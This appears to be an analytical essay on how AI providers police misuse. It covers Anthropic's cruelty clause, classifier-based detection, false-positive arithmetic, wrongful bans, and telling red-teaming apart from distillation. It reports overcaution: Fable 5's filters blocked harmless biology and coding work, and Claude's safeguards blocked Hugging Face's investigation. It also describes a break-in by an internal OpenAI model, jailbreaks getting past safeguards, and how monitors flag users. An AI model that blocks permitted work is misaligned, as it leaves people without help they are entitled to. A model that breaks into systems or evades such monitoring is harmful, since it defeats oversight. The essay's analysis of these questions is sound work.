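Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly as part of its work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. The company says it is "highly uncertain" whether they do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it tested the model and reported a consistent aversion to harm, apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and a tendency to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it. Anthropic does not present this behaviour as proof that Claude feels anything. It said it was looking for "low-cost interventions" in case model welfare is possible.

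Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, rejects the premise because he believes AI systems do not feel or suffer. He also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular, since the company trains Claude on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain and then takes that uncertainty seriously. This is a fair objection to relying on what Claude says about itself. But it doesn't settle whether a model could have welfare, and Anthropic's case for caution requires only that the possibility is real.

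Anthropic's argument for letting Claude end conversations relies on the feature being "low-cost". An abusive user loses only one conversation, and a user whom Claude has misjudged can start another. Losing an account is more serious for the user, so the same argument does not easily justify a ban.

### Could cruelty cost a user the account?

Under its written rules, Anthropic could ban a user for being cruel to Claude. The clause on cruelty does not explicitly mention bans, as Sood (2026) observes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, but Anthropic's general power to sanction users, up to closing the account, applies to *any* suspected violation, and nothing exempts this clause. Anthropic also describes ending conversations as the "primary" mechanism, which leaves room for others. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), citing The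 Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts.

The question matters more for people who reach Claude through the API or another company's product. Anthropic's policy applies to them too, but in its announcement Anthropic mentions conversation-ending only on Claude.ai and Claude Code. To enforce the clause elsewhere, Anthropic might have to act against the account or ask the business customer to deal with its own user. For instance, a company that runs a companion chatbot on Claude could become responsible for a customer who torments the chatbot every evening.

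### Who decides what is needless?

Critics worry that the clause is vague. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported that it leaves open how Anthropic will judge borderline interactions, and Tech Times UK noted that the announcement sets no precise threshold. "Needless" is the most troublesome word, because applying it means deciding whether the user had a good enough reason. Anthropic's explanation, "no discernible purpose", narrows the test somewhat, but someone still has to judge whether there was a purpose. Claude makes that judgment when it ends a conversation, with only the conversation to go on, and Anthropic makes it when it sanctions an account.

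Some research involves being rude to models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes two studies of whether a prompt's tone affects the quality of the answer. Ziqi Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that impolite wording often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found the reverse in 2025. Given 50 multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-4o answered an average of 84.8 percent correctly with the rudest prompts and 80.8 percent with the most polite. They also began testing Claude.

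Anyone reading those prompts would see an insult attached to an exam question and could probably guess that it was an experiment. But if Joel wanted to test whether an hour of abuse makes a model more likely to give in, his transcripts would contain little besides the abuse, so an honest study would look almost exactly like the conduct that Anthropic forbids. He could state his purpose at the start, but that might spoil the experiment by changing how the model behaves.

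People may doubt a project's purpose even when it is stated publicly. In September 2026 a project called the AI Torture Chamber attracted wide attention for altering the internal activity of language models so that their outputs read as expressions of pain. The project drew on a research paper by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg about how models represent pain, and its documentation presented the work as measurement. According to SmarterArticles, a post on X nevertheless urged people to "mass report" the project to GitHub, which hosted it. The project used only open-weight models, none of them Anthropic's, so the clause on cruelty would not have applied, but it shows that observers can disagree about whether the same work is research or needless.

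Anthropic's defenders can reply that its written exceptions cover nearly everyone with a reason to worry. Conduct must also be both sustained and needless to be a violation, so a single outburst does not qualify, however vicious. This answer is sufficient for Hanna and for most people who have insulted a chatbot.

It is less complete for Joel, because Anthropic put the exceptions in the announcement and not in the policy, which contains the clause without them. Other parts of the policy do include exceptions, such as the one for authorised security research in the section on computer systems and the one for parody in the section on disinformation. If Joel had to defend his study of abuse, he could cite the announcement as strong evidence of what Anthropic meant, but he could not point to an exception in the rule he had agreed to follow. Anthropic could fix this by copying one sentence from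 the announcement into the policy.

Even then, the exception for testing would apply only to the clause on cruelty. If Joel's hour of abuse led Claude to produce something harmful, the exception would excuse the insults, but he would still need Anthropic's authorisation for bypassing the guardrail.

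## How do providers detect violations, and how often would they flag the wrong person?

Anthropic's exceptions for pushback and research protect a user only if its detection systems, or the staff who review their results, can recognise these activities. Anthropic says its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments). Staff cannot read that much, so automatic checks come first and people review only some of the cases.

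### From a single message to a sanction

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "classifiers", Claude models prompted or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor the same conversation at once, each looking for a different harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, combines classifiers of this kind with linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. The combination needed a fortieth as much computation as the researchers' baseline, which matters for a system that checks every exchange.

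When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can stop Claude from answering or add instructions that steer the answer. With Fable 5, it passes blocked requests to a less capable model and tells the user. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. A user may therefore get an answer to a request that Anthropic monitors.

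Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards. In 2025 the company said it used "more powerful offline classifiers" to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These classifiers can take longer than a real-time check because no user is waiting for an answer.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, a thousand political posts in the voices of invented people may be an influence campaign, which a single post would not reveal. Anthropic looks for such patterns with a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic has used it to monitor harmful hacking and the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. For computer use, Anthropic says it reviews the users this process identifies and acts against those whose violations it confirms.

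An accurate summary can still mislead. "This user repeatedly tests which dangerous questions the model will answer" describes both Joel, the doctoral student, and Piet, who wants to build a worm. A remark about a thesis in one message out of thousands might distinguish them, and a summary could easily omit it.

Providers also use evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic compares accounts with typical patterns of use and checks its findings against industry reports. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups reported by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Someone had also reportedly used the email address behind at least one account to send phishing messages. This kind of evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on reinterpreting the same ambiguous messages. Anthropic's *EU Digital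 Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source.

It is unclear how often a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's older page *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff audit the automated systems and decide difficult cases. Anthropic's 2025 description mentions "a combination of automated systems and human review" but does not say that someone will look at every account before a ban. The number of bans makes that unlikely. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have required around 2,000 full-time reviewers, although many of those accounts were presumably spam or fraud that needed no careful reading.

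The last step is the decision to impose a sanction, and Anthropic now needs only to suspect a violation. In April 2026, its policy still provided for action "if we learn that you have violated" it, according to the wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*. A classifier's flag is clearly grounds for suspicion, but it may be far from enough to establish what the user did.

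| Step | What Anthropic has described | What these descriptions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Check during the conversation | Classifiers, steering, blocks and switches to a weaker model | Whether blocks count against the account |
| Later check | Stronger classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts | How many conversations they cover |
| Review of the account | Summaries, comparison with typical use, outside reports | How it weighs these signals |
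| Human review | Audits and difficult cases | Which bans a person approves first |
| Sanction | The available measures | How much suspicion each one requires |

Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since knowing exactly what triggers a review would help Piet. That reason doesn't apply to everything in the last column, because knowing whether a person approves a ban would help him little.

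OpenAI says less about how it detects violations. Its help page on deactivated accounts lists grounds for deactivation and explains how to appeal, but not how OpenAI finds violations. In a report on a malware operation it named ScopeCreep, OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which indicates only that the process covers many accounts. OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about whether flags accumulate, because the timetable in its safety checks for developers depends on repeated risky requests.

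### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1 in 10,000 of which is engaged in serious abuse, and its detector catches 95 percent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would sound excellent.

If 10,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts are abusive, a detector might flag 9,500 of them and also wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the rest, which is about 100,000 accounts. Fewer than 9 percent of the flagged accounts would be abusive, because there are so many innocent accounts that even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

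Now suppose a second review keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and only 5 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 8,550 abusers and about 5,000 innocent users, so about 63 percent of the remaining flags are correct. The improvement is large, but if the provider banned everyone still flagged, more than a third of the bans would be mistakes. The provider would also have missed 1,450 abusers.

The result depends strongly on the base rate, which is the share of abusers among all accounts. The table varies the base rate and keeps the same invented detector and review.

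| Share of accounts that are abusive | Correct flags after the detector | Correct flags after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 15% |

Because spam is much more common than planning a biological attack, a provider with equally good detectors for both could be right about most of the people it bans for spam but wrong about most of those it suspects of planning an attack. An overall error rate for all bans would hide this difference.

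Before any flag, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 9,999. The detector is 950 times as likely to flag an abusive account as any other (95 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 10.5. The second review is 18 times as likely to uphold a correct flag as a wrong one (90 percent divided by 5 percent), which raises the odds to about 1.7 to 1, or a 63 percent chance that the account is abusive.

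The factor of 18 depends on the reviewer correcting the detector's mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the same message may wrongly flag it for the same reason the detector did. If the second review kept half of the wrong flags instead of 5 percent, only about 15 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. A reviewer with new evidence, such as a match with an outside threat report or an explanation from the user, should do better.

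The detector is still useful. A flag raises the chance that an account is abusive from 0.01 percent to almost 9 percent, which amply justifies a closer look. Human review need not be prohibitively expensive either. At ten minutes per account, ten reviewers could check the roughly 109,500 flagged accounts in about a year.

### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic has published several figures about its classifiers, but they are counts of requests or sessions, so they cannot be used directly in a calculation about accounts.

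The most precise figure is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on production traffic, or one refusal in 2,000. This includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals on that traffic cannot be higher. The same system also gave strong protection, since in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

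At that rate, someone who sends 2,000 messages a year would get one refusal on average. Even with a tiny error rate per message, sanctioning users after a single refusal could affect a large proportion of a provider's customers, while waiting for ten refusals in a week would affect hardly any ordinary users. The error rate for accounts therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how many refusals trigger a sanction, which Anthropic has not published.

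Refusals also won't be spread evenly across users, since a toxicologist may get several in a morning and someone who asks only about recipes may never get one. Anonto and colleagues sent each model about 10,700 borderline prompts. At the average rate, those prompts would produce about five refusals per model, and almost certainly more in practice.

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much stricter filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, so fewer than 5 percent had at least one. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05 percent figure, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers were different.

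Many of Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* finds the caution understandable, since without safeguards the model would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public.

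After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how much more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and relaxed the filter two months later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic also says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. The 85 percent reduction does not show what share of harmless biology questions the filter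 still catches.

Outsiders can measure how often a safety classifier blocks harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave the model harmless multiple-choice questions from a well-known academic test and counted those it did not answer. According to the study, its results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Anyone can repeat this test, but nobody outside the company can measure wrongful bans the same way, because that would require a sample of banned accounts and enough information to judge each one.

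None of these measurements shows what share of sanctioned accounts had done nothing wrong, which is the figure most relevant to a sanctioned user. Successful appeals don't show it either, because most banned users never appeal.

A generous safety margin is much easier to defend for a filter than for a ban. A user whose harmless question falls within the margin gets a weaker model's answer and can carry on working. If Anthropic also counted such blocks as evidence against the account, users would come under suspicion because of errors it had knowingly accepted. Its statement that a block does not "by itself" indicate a violation suggests that it recognises this problem, but leaves open whether repeated blocks would.

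### Why red-teamers get more flags

An average error rate is a poor guide to Joel's risk of being wrongly flagged, because he isn't an average user. Anthropic's offline classifiers look for attempted jailbreaks, which are a large part of red-teaming. Even a mild project like Joel's, which has no jailbreaks, consists of borderline questions that probably fall within the safety margin. A better classifier may not help him, since it would also detect his tests more reliably.

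Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million accounts in the invented example belong to red-teamers, and that the detector flags 30 percent of them. That makes 3,000 flags, compared with 10 at the ordinary rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the second review, which clears 95 percent of other innocent users, clears only half of the red-teamers because their transcripts do contain attacks. The provider would then sanction 1,500 red-teamers, or 15 percent, compared with 1 in 20,000 of the other innocent users. The detector's overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.103 percent, so the provider could still report an excellent average.

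The provider might not count these sanctions as errors. If Joel deliberately gets past a guardrail without authorisation, he has broken Anthropic's rule, and a classifier that flags him has correctly detected a violation. False-positive statistics would then leave out the researchers whose treatment is in dispute. More accurate detection can help Hanna, the teacher who only argued with a refusal, but a change in the rules or a way to get permission would help Joel more.

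Anthropic wants researchers to do some kinds of testing that its classifiers are designed to detect. It has opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

Defenders have a similar problem because they have to handle the attackers' material. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an internal OpenAI model. Hugging Face first tried to use Claude. Claude's safeguards correctly detected attack material in the logs, but they misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked many requests. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker.

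### The "Cyber Abuse" bans of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. The researcher said that the notice gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and that the ban cost about $500 in credit. Two days before the ban, log4j had published an analysis of the software in a 2025 Samsung television, having used OpenAI's services to help reverse engineer it (take it apart to work out how it functions). The researcher said the work was confined to their own devices and had never involved looking for vulnerabilities or writing code to exploit them.

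VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes similar cases. One user lost a four-year-old account after trying a reverse-engineering tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after asking Codex for a security review of the developer's own code. These cases are also self-reported, and neither proves what triggered OpenAI's action. VPNLab found that Claude users reported refusals for the same kind of work, while the bans were all at OpenAI.

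On 26 October, three days after log4j announced the ban, Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. On 3 November, 11 days after announcing the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. According to 凤凰网, the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

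If the email is genuine, and nothing suggests otherwise, OpenAI has admitted to banning at least one user by mistake. Gogineni's remark suggests that there were others, although OpenAI has not disclosed how many. His explanation also fits the general problem with borderline work, which is that harmless and harmful projects can begin with the same requests. For example, a user might ask for help reading a television's software either to remove its advertising or to find a way into other people's televisions.

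The case doesn't show how common such mistakes are. It became public because log4j had an audience and chose to complain. Many wrongly banned users will not have complained publicly, and some people who complain will have deserved their bans. OpenAI also didn't explain which step had failed. It would need a better detector if a classifier closed the account automatically, but better-informed reviewers if someone looked at the transcripts and agreed with the classifier.

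## What evidence separates disagreement, red-teaming and extraction?

A reviewer who opens a flagged account has to infer what the user was trying to do from the messages, the number of requests, links to other accounts, the user's identity, and anything the user has planned or published. The value of each piece of evidence depends on how much more common it is in one group of users than another, and on how hard it is for an abuser to fake. A study plan that a university filed six months earlier is stronger evidence than the message "I am a researcher", which anyone can type, because few abusers can produce such a plan.

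### What the user asks for

Requests are most informative when only one group of users needs the answer. Hanna, the computing teacher, wants a textbook account of a worm and perhaps a reason for the refusal, and she can stop once she has them. Piet, who wants to build a worm, eventually needs working code. He can disguise the question, but the answer must still contain the code, so a check on answers is harder to fool than a check on questions.

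Joel, the doctoral student, uses a script that works through a fixed list of questions. It moves on to question 212 whether or not the model answered question 211. Someone who needed the answer would ask follow-up questions. Piet could imitate Joel's pattern only by giving up the follow-up questions that make an answer useful. But many red-teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last reply, so their transcripts look more like Piet's.

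A provider can judge how urgent a case is by whether answering the requests would be dangerous, but this is a poor way to sort users, because distillers mostly send harmless requests, as Hanna does, while a red-teamer testing the most important safeguards has to send some of the same requests as Piet.

Whether a user stops early can help distinguish testing from extraction. A tester may need only the first lines of a harmful answer to show that a safeguard fails, while an extractor needs the rest. Some tests require longer answers, though. When Anthropic red-teamed its classifiers, it measured whether attackers got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, which can't be judged from two lines.

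Distillation is hard to recognise from any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt, similar to ones Anthropic had seen in bulk, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A real analyst could have written the same prompt. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, says distillers usually ask a model to reason through difficult science problems, to criticise and improve a line of reasoning, or to grade another model's answers and explain the marks. The Forum adds that people also do each of these for benign reasons, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

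Grading is the clearest case of overlap. Larsen's study of unstable refusals used Claude to grade other models' answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of giving Claude grading tasks so that another model could learn from the scores. Both kinds of request could contain a question, an answer and marking rules. They differ in how the scores are used afterwards, on computers Anthropic can't see.

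Distillation is easier to recognise from a user's requests when the distiller wants something specific, such as the model's hidden reasoning. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 许 reports that Anthropic tested how valuable this reasoning is and found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, against 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. Anthropic now uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract this reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods together have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

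These results suggest that Hanna should rarely trigger such a classifier by asking why Claude refused her. They are less relevant to distillers who collect only ordinary answers.

### Volume, and what distillation campaigns look like

Hanna sends a handful of messages, while Joel sends thousands. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they did this to improve their own models, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

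| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
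| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The totals are enormous, but they average only about 700 exchanges per account. Anonto and colleagues sent about 15 times as many prompts to each model in their study of false refusals, so a provider that ranked accounts by volume alone could put an academic study far above the average account in these campaigns. Volume per account varied widely, though. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from only hundreds of accounts, or several thousand each, and Joel's script would still not stand out among them.

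Anthropic relied on the pattern of requests as well as their number. It describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The hallmarks it names are high volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content valuable for training a model. Joel's study has the first two but largely lacks the third, because a competitor building a coding model has little use for thousands of refusals about computer worms. A study measuring Claude's coding ability would have all three.

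A sudden shift of traffic to a new model can also be innocent. Anthropic observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Independent testers rush to new models on release day too, because that is when people want to know how good they are.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made broader accusations in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of it.

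The advisory also says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. This apparent error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every detail as established.

The agencies advise providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Joel could reach his new account's maximum on his first night. SecureWorld reports that the advisory describes distillers sending thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions of queries may well exceed legitimate use, but the study by Anonto and colleagues shows that thousands do not.

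American companies have reported other cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning that began by early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database of stored conversations. Google Cloud, which also reports extraction attempts against Google's models in 2025, defines such an attack as using "legitimate access to systematically probe" a model for information to train another. Apart from the part about training, this definition would also fairly describe a benchmark study.

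### How China and the companies replied

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), Mao Ning of the foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

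China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless, but spent much of its argument defending distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale, and accused Washington of double standards.

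The ministry is right about distillation as a technique, which the US agencies themselves call legitimate and useful in research. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that leading American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's copyrighted work, which gives the charge of double standards some force. But the comparison with American firms is incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model as authorised when the licence permits it, and a company that does this doesn't need fraudulent accounts. The ministry's reported reply doesn't address the accounts, although they are the best evidence that whoever ran the campaigns knew they lacked permission.

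Nobody outside the providers and governments can fully check this evidence. Anthropic published its conclusions about payment methods and metadata, but not the records behind them. In some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which makes Anthropic's attribution more credible. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees its competitors.

### Linked accounts and hidden identities

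Links between accounts are the strongest sign of a distillation campaign. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A campaign on this scale can hide some of its links, but doing so takes money and organisation. The agencies describe intermediaries that strip out information about users. Providers may also need to compare records with each other, because a campaign may spread its requests over several companies' models.

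A small number of linked accounts is much weaker evidence. If Joel's supervisor pays for four accounts with a department's card and all four run the same experiment, their timing and prompts will match. The accounts of thirty students with the same assignment will match in the same way. Anthropic's usage policy forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection, to get round guardrails, or to send similar inputs that break some other rule, but it does not forbid multiple accounts as such. A reviewer who finds linked accounts therefore still has to work out what they are for.

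A user's stated identity is limited evidence, because distillers can lie about their names and employers even if Hanna and Joel give their real ones. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened verification for all three. A university address still counts in Joel's favour, but less so because abusers want one too.

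The person using an account may not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a skilled team. A reviewer therefore can't assume an elaborate experiment comes from an established laboratory.

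Anonymity alone is weak evidence of extraction. A red-teamer may have good reason to use an ordinary account without announcing the test, such as to see what an ordinary customer gets. An account that claims to belong to a school is far more suspicious if its metadata links it to a competitor's engineers.

### Research plans, reports and publications

Joel's best evidence would be a plan he wrote before starting because, unlike a statement of good intentions, it would limit what he could do. If it specified 2,000 questions, five rewordings of each and an end date, a reviewer could compare it with his log. Piet could write such a plan too, but he would then have to follow it, and asking a list of borderline questions about worms wouldn't get him working code.

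A written plan is less useful for identifying a distiller, who could describe collecting 100,000 coding answers as a benchmark and then follow the plan exactly. Confirmation from a university would help if someone there had examined what would happen to the answers. The lack of a plan isn't evidence of abuse either. Hanna has no reason to write one before arguing with a chatbot, and many hobbyists who find real flaws do so by accident.

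Security researchers traditionally show good faith by reporting their results, but a provider that detects Joel's script tonight can't wait a year for his paper. A prompt report of a serious flaw is more helpful as evidence, especially if it reaches the provider before the provider contacts the user.

A record of useful bug reports doesn't rule out abuse. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Publishing research doesn't rule out abuse either, since DeepSeek publishes technical reports about the models that it allegedly trained on Claude's answers.

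The table combines these signs. "Forbidden content" means extraction by someone like Piet. The last column describes how easily an abuser could make the evidence look innocent.

| Evidence | Disagreement | Red-teaming | Forbidden content | Distillation | How easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | An explanation or a harmless answer | Whatever the test requires | A usable harmful answer | Ordinary tasks, grading or hidden reasoning | Easy to disguise in a question, harder in the answer |
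| Danger if answered | Usually low | Low to high | High | Usually low per request | Hard, if the user needs the harmful answer |
| Volume and repetition | Low | Often high | Low to moderate | Very high in total, sometimes modest per account | Fairly easy, by spreading requests |
| Links between accounts | Rare | Some, within a team or class | Sometimes | Many | Costly to hide on a large scale |
| Identity | Usually open | Open or anonymous | Open, hidden or stolen | Usually hidden or false | Easy to claim, harder if someone checks |
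| Prior research plan | None | Sometimes | Rare | Possible | Easy to write, harder to have confirmed and follow |
| Reports or publication | Complaints or feedback | Common, but later | Occasionally | Sometimes papers about the resulting model | Moderately hard, and too late for many decisions |

The entries are judgments about typical cases, not measured frequencies. They also show why a long list of suspicious features can mislead. A new account that uses an automated script to send repeated prompts at high volume has four such features, but its owner may just have started running a benchmark.

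### How much a piece of evidence changes the odds

Suppose the accounts a provider is considering include 50 innocent users for every distiller, and a distiller is 5 times as likely as an innocent user to have high volume. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 50 by 5 gives 1 to 10, so an account with high volume has about a 9 percent chance of belonging to a distiller.

Now suppose the provider instead finds that the account is closely coordinated with many others, and that this is 100 times as likely from a distiller as from an innocent user. The odds become 100 to 50, or 2 to 1. That is a 67 percent chance that the account belongs to a distiller, so one such account in three would still belong to an innocent user. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic and the agencies put so much effort into finding links between accounts.

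If the account shows both signs, the provider can multiply the odds by 5 and then by 100 only if the signs are independent within each group. The result would be odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. The signs probably aren't independent, because an innocent research team that runs several coordinated accounts is also likely to send a lot of requests. Once the provider knows that such a team's accounts are coordinated, the high volume adds little information.

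The factor of 100 also depends on what counts as coordination. If the provider's system treats a class of students as a coordinated network, many more innocent users will show the sign. If this reduces the factor to 10, the odds are only 1 to 5, and the chance falls from 67 to 17 percent.

Evidence in the user's favour lowers the odds in the same way. Suppose the provider contacts the owner of the coordinated accounts and receives a research plan that matches the log and that a university confirms. If such a plan is 20 times as likely from an innocent user, the odds fall from 2:1 to 1:10, and the chance is back at 9 percent. A typed claim to be a researcher might be equally common in both groups, and would then leave the odds unchanged.

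Users can provide this second kind of evidence only if they know there is something to explain. The three agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice applies to requests providers identify with high confidence as malicious, and that the agencies advise against telling the user. According to SecureWorld, the alterations include shallower reasoning and changes of style. Secrecy has a clear purpose, because a distiller who knew about the change could look for a way around it.

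But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Next Web observes that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers "with no way to know". If it happened to Joel, he would publish false results about the model. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about altered answers. That would protect Joel only if the provider had already recognised him as a researcher.

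### The easiest and hardest users to tell apart

Hanna and a large distillation campaign are the easiest pair to tell apart. She has one account and a few messages about one refusal, and she would gain nothing by coordinating with thousands of strangers. A provider may mistake her for a distiller if it looks only at her question about the model's reasoning, but a quick look at the rest of her account should correct the mistake.

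Hanna and Piet are harder to tell apart at first, because their opening messages may be identical. The difference appears once Piet asks for working code.

The hardest users to tell apart are a red-teamer who tests dangerous requests and an abuser who wants the answers. If Larsen had run the study of repeated harmful requests on a closed model, the provider would have seen a user who kept asking for harmful material after a refusal. The research question explains the repetition, but it doesn't appear in the requests, and an abuser could send the same ones. If the red-teamer and the abuser both worked alone and anonymously, most of the evidence in the table would be missing or the same for both.

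It is also hard to tell a small distillation project from a benchmark of a model's abilities, because the same transcripts can serve both purposes. A researcher may collect answers for a benchmark and decide months later to train a model on them, a decision no classifier could have detected when the answers were collected.

The content of a conversation therefore can't show what a user will do with the answers, whether the provider gave permission, or whether a thousand other accounts are sending the same prompts. The provider can look up the last two in its own records, but it has no record of what the user does later. Even if Joel handed over his plan, his code and his complete log, the provider would still have to rely on his word, or the word of somebody who vouched for him, that he wouldn't pass the harmful answers on.

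## When is a ban justified, and when is a lesser measure better?

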